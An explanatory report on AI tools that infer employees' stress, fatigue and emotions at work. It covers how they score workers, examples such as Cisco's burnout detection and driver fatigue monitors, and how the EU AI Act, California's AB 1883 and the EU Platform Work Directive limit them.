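# AI analysis of employees' psychological state at work: limits set by privacy and consent

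## What the tools infer about employees, and how

Employers have long recorded what their staff do, such as when they arrive, how many calls they take and how many parcels they pack. AI tools that analyse employees' psychological state use these records, or new ones from cameras, microphones and wearable sensors, to estimate how a person feels or how alert they are. The tools produce a psychological indicator, such as a stress score, a drowsiness alarm or a burnout risk. Call centres buy them hoping to lose fewer staff, and mines buy them hoping to reduce accidents. Personnel departments want to learn about low morale before people resign.

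Ordinary monitoring records what employees do without inferring their psychological state. Mac, Yelin and colleagues, in *Exposure to Workplace Surveillance among California Workers*, define workplace surveillance as any instance of an employer tracking and recording an employee's actions. A count of keystrokes fits that definition, and anyone with the log can check it. A stress score computed from the same keystrokes is inferred data, which means that a model derived it rather than the employee supplying it, and it can't be checked against a log. The slang word "bossware" covers both sorts of software, which makes it hard to tell how common psychological inference is.

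### From signal to score

The tools infer employees' psychological state from signals. *Emotion-tracking AI on the job* (Andalibi, 2024) lists vocal tone, facial expressions, data from wearable devices, text, and computer use. *When 'Bossware' Manages Workers* (Tung, Sonn and colleagues, 2025) adds body movements and heart rate. Some of these signals come from equipment the employer already runs, such as the phone system, the chat server or the shared calendar. Others require a device that the employee wears or faces. *Monitoring Employees' Workplace Performance through AI Workplace Health, Safety and Wellbeing Tools* (Ballot Jones, 2025) identifies several on the market: Guardian, a dashboard unit that follows a driver's eyes; the Muse headband and Neurable headphones, which track brain activity with the aim of raising productivity; and SmartCap, a cap for construction workers that reads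 brain activity for signs of fatigue and logs the wearer's location.

Software then reduces the recording to features, which are numbers that describe it. From video of an eye, it might calculate the share of each minute in which the lids are closed. Typing yields the gaps between keystrokes and the rate of corrections, a calendar yields the number of meetings after hours, and a pulse sensor yields the variation in time between heartbeats. Speech yields data on both the words and their delivery. MediaPost's *Meta Patent Tracks Emotions, Could Impact Ads* (2026) reports that a wearable device patented by Meta would transcribe the wearer's words and separately analyse how they were spoken, including tone, pace, pauses and breathing.

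Next, a model has to learn which combinations of features go with which state, using examples that have already been labelled with the state. The labels usually come from the people being studied or from observers. Developers can ask people how they feel ("how stressed were you in the past hour, from 1 to 5?") and train the model to predict the reply. Or they can pay observers to watch clips or read messages and mark each one "angry", "calm" and so on, and train the model to predict those marks. The two methods can give different labels. A worker who hides irritation well would report it on a questionnaire, while an observer would mark the same clip "calm". A model trained on observers' labels will repeat that mistake and still score well on its own test, because the test uses observers' labels too. It is disputed whether either kind of label leads to a tool that can identify who is really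 stressed.

Labels can also come from instruments. Fatigue Science, a Canadian company, spent a decade putting wearables on industrial workers and collected anonymised data on more than five million sleeps, tagged with details such as the sleeper's work schedule. Its software, Readi, combines those data with a mathematical model of fatigue that came out of US Army research. According to Ballot Jones, Readi can now estimate how tired a worker is without a wearable, using a roster, some basic personal details and perhaps a sleep survey. Workers who refuse to wear a device can therefore still have their fatigue estimated.

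Once trained, the model turns new data into a score. Many people speak slowly or frown by habit, so a sensible design compares each person with their own past. The simplest version of that comparison is

z = (x − m) / s

where x is today's value of a feature, m is that person's average and s is how much the value normally varies for them. Suppose an employee usually waits 0.4 seconds before replying to a customer, give or take 0.1, and today waits 0.7. Then z is 3, an unusual day for this employee, though another person might pause that long every time. The model weighs many such deviations together and puts the total on a scale, say from 0 to 100. Somebody at the vendor or the employer must also pick a threshold above which the system acts. A low one catches more people under strain and bothers more people who are fine.

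### One call-centre employee, step by step

Cisco sells a feature called agent burnout detection with its Webex call-centre software. Cisco's public instructions for the feature are detailed enough for a reader to trace most of what happens to the data of a single employee, or "agent".

An administrator, not the agent, switches detection on, for all agents or for those picked from a list. Cisco recommends that employers tell the agents and mention that the feature uses AI. The administrator also decides which kinds of idle time the model should ignore, such as team meetings and training, because the model treats the rest as genuine. If the administrator forgot to exclude training, the model would count those hours as time the agent spent idle between calls.

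From then on the system collects call data, operational data and transcripts of the agent's conversations. Once it has at least 120 voice calls from the agent's last 30 active days, or about four a day, it trains a model for that agent alone, on the grounds that each person responds to stress differently. Cisco does not explain in its instructions what counted as "burnt out" in the examples from which the model learned. It describes its algorithms as proprietary and refers customers to a separate technical note on how the model works.

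The agent gets a new score after every call. Cisco retrains the model every 15 days on the preceding 30 days of data to keep it current. If the model looks for departures from an agent's recent pattern, a month of steady overwork may gradually become the pattern. The feature also has known limits. It works only for calls in English, and when two agents handle a call, the system credits the whole transcript to the primary agent, whose score may therefore be based partly on a colleague's words.

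When an agent's burnout score crosses the threshold, the software offers a one-minute break before the next call, at most once in 90 minutes and three times a shift. The break is all that the agent is certain to notice. Cisco says the status code that marks it is not meant to be visible to agents. Supervisors have a report that lists how many of these breaks each agent received, alongside the agent's workload and performance. Cisco explains that more breaks indicate higher burnout scores, so a supervisor can roughly infer the scores from the report. The employer's other software, or an authorised partner's, can also fetch the scores through a programming interface and act on them.

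Cisco tells customers not to use the output for appraisals, pay, penalties or decisions about employment, but this instruction works only if the employer is willing to follow it.

It is hard to establish how many call centres use the feature, and announcements are an unreliable guide. In the best-known case, First Horizon, an American bank, took part in a pilot in which the breaks showed agents a montage of family photographs set to their favourite songs. *First Horizon Bank Receives Backlash for "Bleak" Tactic* (Mitchell, 2024) quotes a vice-president of the bank who was "all in" on the programme. After people on social media compared it to dystopian television, the bank stated that it had not rolled the programme out to its contact-centre teams.

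### Why the recipient matters

If an agent's score is wrongly high and only the agent sees it, the mistake causes a minute's annoyance. Fatigue Science's watch works in roughly this way, notifying the wearer when their rating falls too low. A line manager who sees the same score might move the agent to a quieter queue, or might remember it when a promotion comes up, and the agent would have no way of knowing which. Human resources (HR) can keep the score alongside absence and pay records for years.

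A safety team has a narrower job. Seeing Machines, the Australian company that makes Guardian, has people on duty around the clock to review the events its software flags. Such a team has to know immediately which driver is nodding off, so anonymous results would not be useful. But it doesn't need the driver's history after the shift ends. A security team would read the agent's score differently, as a possible sign that the agent will make a careless mistake or has a grievance against the company.

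In a survey by Andalibi and colleagues, 33% of participants worried that employers would use inferences about emotion to make unjust employment decisions. Andalibi and Karen Boyd found that patent applications for workplace emotion AI advertised support for well-being and safety, but also help with promoting people, firing them and assigning their tasks. A tool's results can also reach more recipients over time. Ballot Jones uses the term "function creep" for the covert reuse of surveillance that an employer introduced for a different purpose, and argues that health and safety tools are especially prone to it because hardly anyone objects to them at first.

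Twenty-six Meta employees allege in a lawsuit that the company scored their productivity from keystrokes, screen content, messages and email, then used the scores to choose whom to lay off in 2026. A federal judge declined to halt the layoffs but saw "serious questions" in the case, according to Human Resources Director's *Employee monitoring vs listening* (2026). The alleged scores concerned activity rather than mood, but other tools infer stress from messages and keystrokes too.

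Fortune's *Your boss's monitoring app didn't just watch you* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes researchers who logged 121 instances in which nine monitoring platforms sent workers' data to outside firms, including Meta. Those were general monitoring products, but a vendor of stress scores that used similar tracking code would leak more intimate data.

### Stress, fatigue, mood and burnout

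Vendors and journalists use "stress", "fatigue", "mood" and "burnout" almost interchangeably, although these states last for different lengths of time and call for different remedies. Stress is the response of body and mind to a demand, and it can rise and fall within one phone call. Fatigue is a reduced capacity to stay alert or perform, typically from too little sleep or too many hours of work, and a person can be exhausted without being upset. Mood is a general pleasant or unpleasant feeling that lasts for hours or days. Burnout takes far longer to develop, and the World Health Organization describes it as the result of chronic workplace stress that has not been successfully managed, with exhaustion, growing distance from the job and a sense of achieving less.

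By that standard, a burnout score that changes after every call probably measures stress rather than burnout. TechRadar's *Cisco Webex can now tell if a contact center employee is burnt* also described Cisco's feature as a way to identify "signs of fatigue". The choice of word matters legally, because laws that forbid employers to read emotions may still let them detect a driver's drowsiness.

Mood tracking has the weakest record of actual products. The Irish Times recalled in 2026 that an executive at WeWork, the office-rental company, once proposed using cameras and listening devices to track people's moods across its buildings. The prototype scored an uncomfortable smile highly, and WeWork did not go ahead with the plan. Burger King's headset assistant, Patty, notes whether cashiers forget to say please and thank you, according to Knowable Magazine's *Your boss is watching you* (2026).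 This tracks words rather than mood, though a manager could easily mistake it for a measure of friendliness.

### Three meanings of "vulnerability"

Some vendors say their tools can find employees who are "vulnerable" or "at risk", terms that have at least three meanings. In occupational health, they refer to the chance that a person will become mentally ill or burn out. Cisco's feature is a documented example, and the natural response to a high score is support, such as rest, fewer calls, or perhaps a conversation.

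In computer security, a vulnerable employee is one whom an outsider could manipulate, mainly through phishing, the use of fraudulent messages to trick people into handing over passwords. Security teams commonly estimate this vulnerability by sending staff harmless imitations and recording who clicks. Employees who click are usually given training or tighter limits on what they can access. This method does not require inferring emotions, but a team that believed tired or anxious people click more often would have a reason to start inferring them.

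"Vulnerability" can also mean the predicted risk that an employee will resign or break the rules. Benjamin Granger, chief workplace psychologist at the survey-software company Qualtrics, told Human Resources Director that employers who want to predict who will perform well or leave should combine records of behaviour, survey answers and free-text comments. Granger added that large language models can now extract from such text how strongly people feel about an issue and what they intend. Granger was describing a method, and Qualtrics sells related software, but Granger also said employers should be open about what they collect and use it first to improve employees' working lives. In this sense of the word, the vulnerable party is the employer, who could lose a worker or a secret. A high score could bring the employee a pay rise or an investigation. A tool bought to find people at risk of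 illness could also predict resignations or rule-breaking with few changes to its inputs, so a buyer who asks only for "vulnerability detection" has not yet said what the tool is for.

### How common the tools are

The consulting firm Gartner estimates that nearly two-thirds of large American companies monitor employees in some form, according to The Irish Times. In an OECD survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers, 90% in the United States and an average of 79% in the European countries covered said their firms use algorithmic management, meaning software that instructs, monitors or evaluates workers. The survey figures are from *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* (2025) by TUAC, which represents trade unions at the OECD.

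Workers report much less monitoring than managers do. In a survey reported in Eurofound's *A new world of work*, 17% of European workers said that a computer programme monitors their performance to a large or some extent. The figures probably differ because managers answer yes if their firm has any such tool, while workers answer only for themselves. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) surveyed all 27 EU countries in 2024 and 2025 and found that digital monitoring mostly concerns working hours and entry or exit.

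None of these figures measures how common psychological inference is. The closest is TUAC's report that 55% of American firms monitor workers' conversations. But the OECD defines the corresponding practice as monitoring the "content or tone" of conversations, calls or emails, so a firm that only searches emails for banned words would count. Andalibi writes that over half of large US employers use emotion AI, citing a Gartner page on the future of employee monitoring, but the number most likely describes monitoring of every kind. Emotion and stress tools are on sale and in use in some call centres and other industries, but the share of workplaces using them is unknown.

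In October 2026 a coalition of research and labour organisations published *Bossware Comes to California*, which draws on first-hand accounts from 25 workers in fields including healthcare, warehousing, software engineering and cleaning. Lansing (2026) writes in *Are You Sure You're Not Being Surveilled At Work?* that the report names dozens of platforms and describes the collection of facial features, eye movement, gait and voice, often without the workers' knowledge or consent. Some of the systems keep tracking people after working hours. Víctor Sánchez, whose organisation belongs to the coalition, called the secret tracking of emotional states one of the most frightening things it had learnt. Twenty-five accounts gathered by organisations that campaign for tighter rules can establish that a practice exists but not how many employers follow it, and workers cannot report emotion tracking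 they do not know about.

Patents are even weaker evidence, though they attract more attention. The Irish Times lists a Microsoft filing for a system that records body language and expressions in meetings, an Amazon filing on tracking emotions through the voice, and an Nvidia filing on inferring emotions from audio. *Meta patented a wearable that listens all day to guess your feelings* (Toohey, 2026) relays a July 2026 report by the technology site 404 Media on Meta's patent for the wearable emotion tracker. A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention but doesn't require the owner to build it, and most patents never become products. These filings show that large companies consider emotion inference worth protecting, but not how many employees face it today.

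### Four views of when employers may use them

People who accept these facts still disagree about what employers should be allowed to do. Some would forbid employers to infer emotions at all. California's new law comes close to this position, as does the EU's ban, which has exceptions for medical and safety uses. Others would allow monitoring only where it protects life or health, such as detecting that a lorry driver is falling asleep. A more permissive group would accept any use that follows data protection rules, such as those requiring a stated purpose and strict handling of health data. A fourth group would let employees decide, so that a tool analyses only those who freely agree to it.

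This disagreement is partly about values, but facts could settle some of the rest. If the tools cannot tell who is stressed, banning them loses very little, and employees who consent get nothing in return. If reports on whole teams told employers what they need to know while concealing each member, the case for data-protection rules would be much stronger. If the most strained employees were the first to opt out, a system based on consent would miss the people the tool was bought to help. Whether monitoring leaves employees better off matters to all four views.

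## The case for banning emotional inference at work

Some people think employers should not infer emotions at all, even when the employee agrees. They argue that the science behind the tools is weak and that employers have too much power over their employees. They also regard feelings as private, unlike a count of packed parcels.

In *Comments to Dutch DPA on Emotion Recognition Prohibition under EU AI Act* (2024), the Electronic Privacy Information Center in Washington told the Dutch privacy regulator that emotion recognition should be banned in every setting. It pointed out that people often display emotions they don't feel. EU legislators adopted a narrower ban in the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. They gave a similar reason in Recital 44, one of the introductory paragraphs that explain the law's purpose, citing "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of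 such systems because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations.

A ban based only on weak science ought to end once somebody builds an accurate tool. EPIC therefore adds that the harm to privacy and autonomy exists whether or not the product works. An employee might lose a promotion because a faulty tool marked them as angry when they were calm. An accurate tool would reveal to the manager anger that the employee had decided to keep quiet.

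Consent doesn't settle the matter, because the person asking for it has power over the employee's pay, shifts and dismissal. An employee may agree for fear of the consequences of refusing. EPIC makes this point most directly about schools, where it considers real consent virtually impossible because students can seldom withdraw it or move elsewhere. Employees can resign, but someone who needs the wage has little more freedom than a student. A ban also protects employees who would refuse, since nobody can then hold the refusal against them.

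The argument from privacy would hold even if employers and workers had equal power. It appears most plainly in supporters' letters to legislators about California's new statute, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1883* (2026) reproduces. Oakland Privacy, a campaign group, wrote that workers "are not owned by their employers" and have only agreed to render services. On this view, an employment contract gives the employer a claim on someone's work but not on how they feel while doing it. The California Labor Federation, the union body that sponsored the bill, warned that brain data could let employers infer opinions and feelings that workers have not chosen to share.

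The federation also gave examples of how employers might use the information. It wrote that software from the company Verint had monitored call-centre workers for the insurers MetLife and Humana to make sure they sounded happy and receptive, and had told supervisors which workers received the most corrections. It added that Perceptyx, which analyses employee surveys, claimed it could produce a "union vulnerability index" of the groups most likely to organise. These descriptions come from a federation campaigning for the bill, but they explain why unions treat emotional inference as a threat to their members' bargaining power as well as their privacy.

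The EU gave some of these reasons more weight than others. Its ban applies only to workplaces and educational institutions, and companies may still analyse their customers' emotions, subject to the rules for "high-risk" systems. The methods are no more reliable for customers than for employees, but employers have power over their employees. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, a think tank's commentary on the ban, identifies that imbalance as the main justification for the ban. EPIC's demand for a ban everywhere is more consistent with the scientific argument, but it goes well beyond what the EU or California has adopted.

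### What the EU prohibits

The ban is in Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act and has applied since 2 February 2025. Legislators amended Article 5 in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a notice from the Slovenian regulator AKOS. They prohibited AI systems that produce non-consensual sexual images or child abuse material. They left the rule on emotions unchanged, as a marked-up copy of the Act in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The new rule on sexual images does not apply if the person depicted has given explicit consent. Legislators did not add a similar exception for employees, although they could have.

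The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how the Commission reads the ban. It published them on 4 February 2025, and they have been available in all official EU languages since 29 July 2025, according to Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a page from a German regulator. They do not bind anyone, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority. The Commission's February text divides the ban into four conditions, all of which must hold:

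1. Someone places an AI system on the EU market, puts it into service for this specific purpose, or uses it.
2. The system infers emotions.
3. This happens in a workplace or an educational institution.
4. The system is not intended for medical or safety reasons.

Under the first condition, a vendor can break the law by selling a tool, as can an employer by using one. The exception in the fourth condition is narrow, and the Commission would not let an employer use it to justify monitoring general stress levels as a health measure.

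The second condition depends on what counts as an emotion. Recital 18 lists eleven examples, including anger, shame, satisfaction and amusement. The European Commission wants regulators to read the list broadly, so reporting an "angry attitude" instead of anger still counts. Physical states such as pain and fatigue are outside the ban, and so is merely observing an expression. For example, a broadcaster may count how often its newsreaders smile at the camera. Software meets the condition if it infers from the smile that the newsreader is happy, or from a missing smile that a shop assistant is angry with customers.

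Article 5(1)(f) does not mention biometric data, but the Commission interprets it as banning only systems that infer emotion from such data. The Act elsewhere defines an emotion recognition system as one that works from biometric data, and the Commission thinks the ban should have a similar scope. Biometric data include a person's face, voice, posture, gait, heartbeat and way of typing. According to the Commission, the ban covers inferring emotion from keystrokes but not from written text, because the words themselves are not biometric data.

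If an employee types a furious email, an employer that detects the anger from the rhythm of the keystrokes breaks the law, but one that detects it by running the finished email through a language model does not, even though both learn the same thing. The Commission's example of text analysis is software that judges the tone of an article, which is harmless, but the same reasoning applies equally to employees' messages. One could defend the distinction by arguing that people choose their words and can reread them before sending, whereas a voice or typing rhythm reveals their feelings unintentionally. That won't satisfy anyone who mainly objects to the employer learning about feelings at all.

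The gap matters because text is the easiest signal to collect. Cisco's burnout detection might fall outside the ban because it uses call data and transcripts. However, the Commission gives no workplace example of transcribed speech, and a regulator could object that the transcript came from a voice recording. The case for applying the ban would be much stronger if the software also analysed how the agent sounded.

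The European Commission reads "workplace" broadly too. The word takes in offices, warehouses, shops, cars, temporary sites and virtual spaces, and it protects contractors, trainees and volunteers as well as employees. It also covers job applicants, on the grounds that the imbalance of power begins at recruitment. The guidelines contain several examples:

- A call centre may not use webcams and voice recognition to track its employees' anger, but it may track the anger of its customers.
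- An employer may not use software to monitor the emotional tone of a team's video calls, even to prevent conflict.
- A supermarket may not use cameras to check whether its staff are happy.
- A company may not use emotion recognition in job interviews or during a probationary period.

A system aimed at other people will sometimes also record employees. Cameras used to detect aggressive behaviour at a football stadium, for example, also film the security guards. The Commission would exempt such a system from the ban because the guards are not its target, provided that the operator takes precautions and the guards are not harmed as a result. The Commission also allows tools for an employee's own training, under strict conditions. It is a separate question whether a report on a whole team's mood counts as inferring the emotions of "a natural person", the term used in the article.

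Article 99 of the Act, as Osborne Clarke reproduces it, sets the maximum fine at €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €2 billion could face a fine of up to €140 million. For small and medium-sized businesses the lower of the two figures applies, so a firm with a turnover of €10 million would risk at most €700,000. When setting a fine, authorities consider whether the breach was intentional, how many people it affected and how much damage they suffered. The fines are administrative, and Article 99 provides no compensation for the employee. Member states may also pass laws that give workers more protection than the Act does, for example by removing the medical exception.

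### Two legal definitions of biometric data

The biometric requirement raises a further difficulty because EU law defines biometric data in two ways. The AI Act defines them as personal data that result from "specific technical processing" of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, also requires that the data allow or confirm the person's unique identification.

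A tool that measures stress doesn't have to identify anyone, because an employer that hands out wristbands already knows who is wearing each one. A pulse record alone might not be enough to identify the wearer. It may therefore fall outside the GDPR's definition of biometric data, though it would meet the AI Act's. In a footnote, the European Commission applies the AI Act's definition to the ban and the GDPR's definition to questions of data protection.

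The Future of Privacy Forum replies that the Commission's reading disregards Recital 14 of the AI Act, which calls for interpreting "biometric data" in line with the GDPR's concept of the term. If a court followed the recital strictly, many tools that cannot identify a person would fall outside the ban. The ban would probably still cover tools that analyse faces and voices, since these can usually identify someone, but its application to heart rate and typing rhythm would be open to dispute. The Commission's reading fits the purpose of the ban better, because employees have the same reasons to object whether or not the data could identify them. But an employer facing a large fine would have a serious argument against that reading in court.

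In 2022, Hungary's data protection authority ordered Budapest Bank to stop using AI to analyse emotions in recorded calls. The authority stressed that employees are vulnerable because they are in a subordinate position. It did not classify the voice data as biometric in the GDPR's strict sense, but treated them as ordinary personal data that called for extra care. It could still stop the bank because the GDPR also protects ordinary personal data. By contrast, the AI Act's ban on inferring emotions at work, as the Commission reads it, applies only if the data are biometric.

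### What California prohibits

California's legislature took a different route. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Assembly Bill 1883 (AB 1883) on 30 September 2026, and it became Chapter 853 of that year's statutes, adding sections 1580 to 1583 to the Labor Code. GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026), a legislative tracking page, carries the enacted text. Under section 1581, an employer may not use a workplace surveillance tool with AI on employees for either of two purposes:

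- recognising an individual's emotional state, or making inferences or predictions about it;
- collecting neural data, meaning information from measurements of an employee's central or peripheral nervous system.

The statute does not require that a tool use biometric data. It defines a workplace surveillance tool as anything that collects employees' data, activities, communications, actions, biometrics or behaviours by means other than direct observation by a person. Software that scans emails for signs of anger therefore seems to fall within California's ban, though not the EU's. *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, described the law more narrowly than the legislature wrote it, as a ban on predicting emotional states from biometric data.

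The rule on neural data is stricter still, because it applies to collection. An employer that used headbands to record office workers' brain activity would break it even if nobody inferred an emotion from the recording. The definition of neural data excludes information that software infers from non-neural sources, such as a guess about somebody's concentration from webcam footage.

In other respects the Californian law is narrower. It protects employees, defined as people employed by an employer, and does not mention job applicants. It doesn't define "emotional state", so it is unclear whether stress or burnout counts. It is also unclear how far a clause on tools used "to ensure safety" limits the ban. But the law defines employers broadly, including labour contractors, cities, school districts and the University of California.

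Section 1583 exempts some work on aircraft and on products or services for national security, military, space or defence purposes. The exemption applies only to operations covered by a federal statute, regulation or binding contract, and only where the employer reasonably needs the tool to comply. A defence company couldn't rely on it to monitor the mood of its canteen staff unless a federal contract required that.

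The Labor Commissioner, who heads the state's labour standards agency, can investigate violations, issue citations and sue. Public prosecutors can also enforce the law. Either may ask a court for punitive damages, legal fees and an order to stop the practice. The penalty is up to $500 per violation, but the statute does not define a single violation. If an employer scored 300 call-centre agents and the Commissioner counted one violation per agent, the maximum would be $150,000. If each scored call counted as a violation and each agent took 30 calls a day, the maximum would be $4.5 million a day. How the Commissioner and the courts count violations will largely determine whether big employers take the penalty seriously.

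AB 1883 gives employees no clear way to claim a penalty without an official's help. CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026), which reproduces successive versions of the official summary, shows that earlier drafts let employees sue and that legislators later removed that right. But section 1582 still provides that "an employee, the Labor Commissioner, or a public prosecutor" may recover a penalty, and that the money may go to the employee.

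Legislators removed several other provisions from the bill. The April 2026 version also barred employers from using surveillance tools to draw inferences from how people walk, or to learn who was taking part in legally protected activity such as union organising. It restricted facial recognition to unlocking devices and secure areas, prohibited inferences about traits such as religious belief, disability and veteran status, and protected independent contractors. Some public summaries, including the one at the top of GovBuddy's page, still describe this version. The final text, which the Assembly approved by 56 votes to 8, keeps the bans on inferring emotions and collecting neural data.

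The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The enacted text has no urgency clause and sets no date of its own, so the general rule for Californian statutes applies.

### The ban for platform workers

The EU's Platform Work Directive of October 2024 goes further than the AI Act for people who find work through apps. It prohibits digital labour platforms from using automated systems to process personal data about a worker's emotional or psychological state, whether or not the data is biometric. "Psychological state" is broader than "emotion" and would more naturally include stress and burnout. Because the ban is on processing data, it also appears to cover information that workers supply themselves. If a courier told the app's support chat about feeling anxious, the platform could not feed that message into the software that assigns deliveries.

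Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) report in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* that about 43 million people in the EU work through apps, and that companies such as Uber and Deliveroo use algorithms to hire workers, assign tasks, set pay and fire people. The EU's new directive on gig work gives these workers the right to learn about automated systems, to have a person review important decisions and to contest them, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* (2026).

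A directive requires member states to pass their own laws, and until they do, workers generally can't enforce it against a private company. Most states missed this directive's deadline of 2 December 2026. On 1 December, Simet and Bacciarelli counted three that had adopted the necessary laws (Italy, Slovakia and Estonia) and found that about half of the other 24 were still debating theirs. Stawiska (2026) gave the final number as four in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*. The fourth seems to be Lithuania, which is listed with the other three in the keywords of a Hungarian report, Haász's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026). For now, platform workers in most of the EU have to rely on the AI Act and the GDPR.

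| | EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(f) | California, AB 1883 | EU Platform Work Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Biometric data, on the Commission's reading | Any employee data that a surveillance tool collects; separate ban on collecting neural data | Any personal data that automated systems process |
| States covered | Emotions, read broadly; not pain or fatigue | "Emotional state", which the law does not define | Emotional or psychological state |
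| Exceptions | Medical and safety reasons | Safety, in unclear terms; some federal aviation, space, security and defence work | None in the ban itself |
| Role of consent | Does not lift the ban | Does not lift the ban | Does not lift the ban |
| Remedy | Fine of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover | Penalty of up to $500 per violation; court orders, punitive damages and legal fees | Depends on each member state's law |
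| Position in December 2026 | Applies since February 2025 | Applies from 1 January 2027 | Four of 27 states met the deadline |

### Is a ban too broad?

Employers in California objected that the bill would outlaw ordinary equipment. The League of California Cities and the California State Association of Counties argued in April 2026 that a court might apply it to security cameras, identity badges, GPS trackers, and office software such as Teams and Slack. These record where people are or what they are doing, so they might reveal a worker's protected activity. A coalition of business groups, including TechNet and the California Grocers Association, added that cameras can't turn off automatically during a strike.

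The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replied that recent amendments had met many of these concerns, since employers could keep their surveillance tools and would lose only certain invasive uses. It also rejected the local governments' remark that some of the technologies conjured up "images from science fiction", because companies were already selling tools to read emotions and brain activity. The objection was reasonable when applied to the April draft, but legislators later removed the clause on protected activity. The enacted ban does not cover a camera or badge reader that infers no emotions.

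The business groups also listed uses they considered legitimate, including software that detects shouting or calls for help, spots unsafe driving, or flags inappropriate behaviour towards customers. Oakland Privacy had predicted such examples and answered that other methods could do each job just as well, though it did not address them individually. The shouting example has a simpler answer, because software can detect a loud voice without judging whether the speaker is angry, and the European Commission expressly says that a system may detect a raised voice. Flagging inappropriate behaviour towards customers is harder to separate from inferring emotion, because a program might label an agent "hostile" from tone alone.

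The final Californian text still leaves a problem with staff surveys. Business groups complained that a database of survey answers might count as a workplace surveillance tool. They were worried about the rules on religion and health, which have been removed, but the same reasoning applies to emotions. Many employers ask for written comments once a year and have AI sort them into "frustrated" and "satisfied". A literal reading of the statute could prohibit that, even though employees wrote the comments for the employer to read. A court might decide that voluntary answers are not surveillance. Until one does, a cautious employer would have people read the comments. The EU's biometric requirement avoids this problem, but it also lets employers analyse private messages that were not written for them.

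### Where does an emotion begin and end?

A different objection, from the Future of Privacy Forum, is that the EU has banned inferring something it has not clearly defined. The Act does not distinguish emotions from moods, so it is unclear whether a tool that reports a persistently low mood is inferring an emotion. The ban does not cover pain and fatigue, but software can mistake their effects on the face for emotions. Someone with drooping eyelids and a slack mouth may be sad or may have slept badly, so a vendor could sell much the same camera as a detector of either sadness or fatigue.

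It is less clear whether the ban covers inferring intentions. The Act's definition of an emotion recognition system refers to "emotions or intentions", while the ban refers only to emotions. The think tank infers that the ban is narrower than the definition, but the European Commission and the Dutch data protection authority read the ban as covering both. The think tank gives the example of software that watches employees' faces in video calls and predicts who is about to resign. That software is illegal on the Commission's reading, but it might be lawful on the narrower one if it never classified anyone as unhappy in making its prediction.

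It is also unclear how the ban applies to a product with another main purpose, such as meeting transcription software that can also label speakers' emotions. In a footnote to its guidelines, the Commission suggests that the ban may apply to a vendor whose product is merely capable of inferring emotions. An employer that bought the product but left that function switched off would have a good argument that it had inferred nothing.

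The Commission generally reads "emotion" widely and judges each case on its facts. This makes it harder to evade the ban by relabelling, but it leaves honest vendors with little certainty, and a company facing a fine of 7% of its turnover will argue for a narrower reading. The Platform Work Directive's phrase, "emotional or psychological state", removes most of the doubt about mood and stress. It is less clear on alertness, which is arguably also a psychological state and which platforms may want to monitor to detect dangerously tired drivers.

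Legislators could fix some of this vagueness with better definitions, so it is more an objection to how the present bans are written than to banning emotional inference. A rule that instead permitted only fatigue detection would have the same problem, because regulators would still have to decide whether a given camera was measuring tiredness or distress.

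## The case for monitoring when life or health is at risk

People who would allow monitoring only for safety base their case on the danger to others. A lorry driver who falls asleep may kill other road users, who were never asked whether they accepted the risk. A pilot's passengers and a crane operator's workmates are in the same position. By contrast, hardly anyone else is worse off if a call-centre agent hides a bad mood. On this view, a driver's refusal to be monitored carries some weight but isn't decisive, just as drivers can't opt out of the speed limit.

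Driver fatigue is common enough to take seriously. NRMA's *The best safety systems to prevent driver fatigue* (2025), an article from an Australian motoring organisation, attributes an estimated one in five crashes to fatigue and describes these as almost three times as likely to be fatal as others. In a survey that McCartt and colleagues published in 2000, nearly half of 593 long-haul lorry drivers said they had fallen asleep at the wheel, and a quarter of the 593 said they had done so in the past year. People are bad at predicting when they will nod off, so a good detector would help even drivers who intend to stop in time.

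The safety argument applies only when an employee's state is linked to serious physical harm, and that link is hard to find for, say, a tired accountant. The detector must also work, and the argument is weaker if a less intrusive measure would prevent the same accidents.

### How fatigue detectors work

Many commercial drowsiness detectors rely on the eyes. An infrared camera on the dashboard films the driver, and software measures how far the eyelids are open and what share of the time they are closed, which is known as PERCLOS. Guardian, Seeing Machines' dashboard unit, also uses eyelid shape, the pupils and head position. The company trained its software on data from more than 500 drivers whom experts had verified as drowsy.

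In one Australian freight fleet, an event counted as fatigue only if the driver's eyes stayed closed for at least 1.5 seconds. The monitoring unit sounded an alarm, shook the seat and sent a clip to the vendor's monitoring centre, where a trained reviewer watched three seconds of video to decide whether the driver was drowsy. A person reviews the clip because the software makes mistakes. A driver who looks down at a phone can set off the alarm, and some sunglasses block the infrared light the unit relies on.

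Other systems do not track the eyes. Lane-departure warnings react when the vehicle drifts. CardioWheel, a sensor-fitted steering wheel, detects the driver's heartbeat through the hands. SmartCap's headband, the LifeBand, uses electrodes to record brainwaves (electroencephalography, or EEG). Predictive software such as Readi needs no sensor in the cab. Employers can also test people before a shift, for example with a three-minute reaction test on a tablet.

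### How accurate they are

The Australian Automobile Association's *Evaluation, validation, and comparison of fatigued driving monitoring technologies* describes the most useful comparison, a $1.1 million Australian project led by Professor Clare Anderson. In one part, Monash University researchers tested several devices on a closed track and recorded how often drivers left their lane or nearly crashed. NRMA reports that a driver who set off a single Guardian alarm was six times more likely to show mild impairment, meaning one lane deviation in five minutes, and 27 times more likely to have a near-crash.

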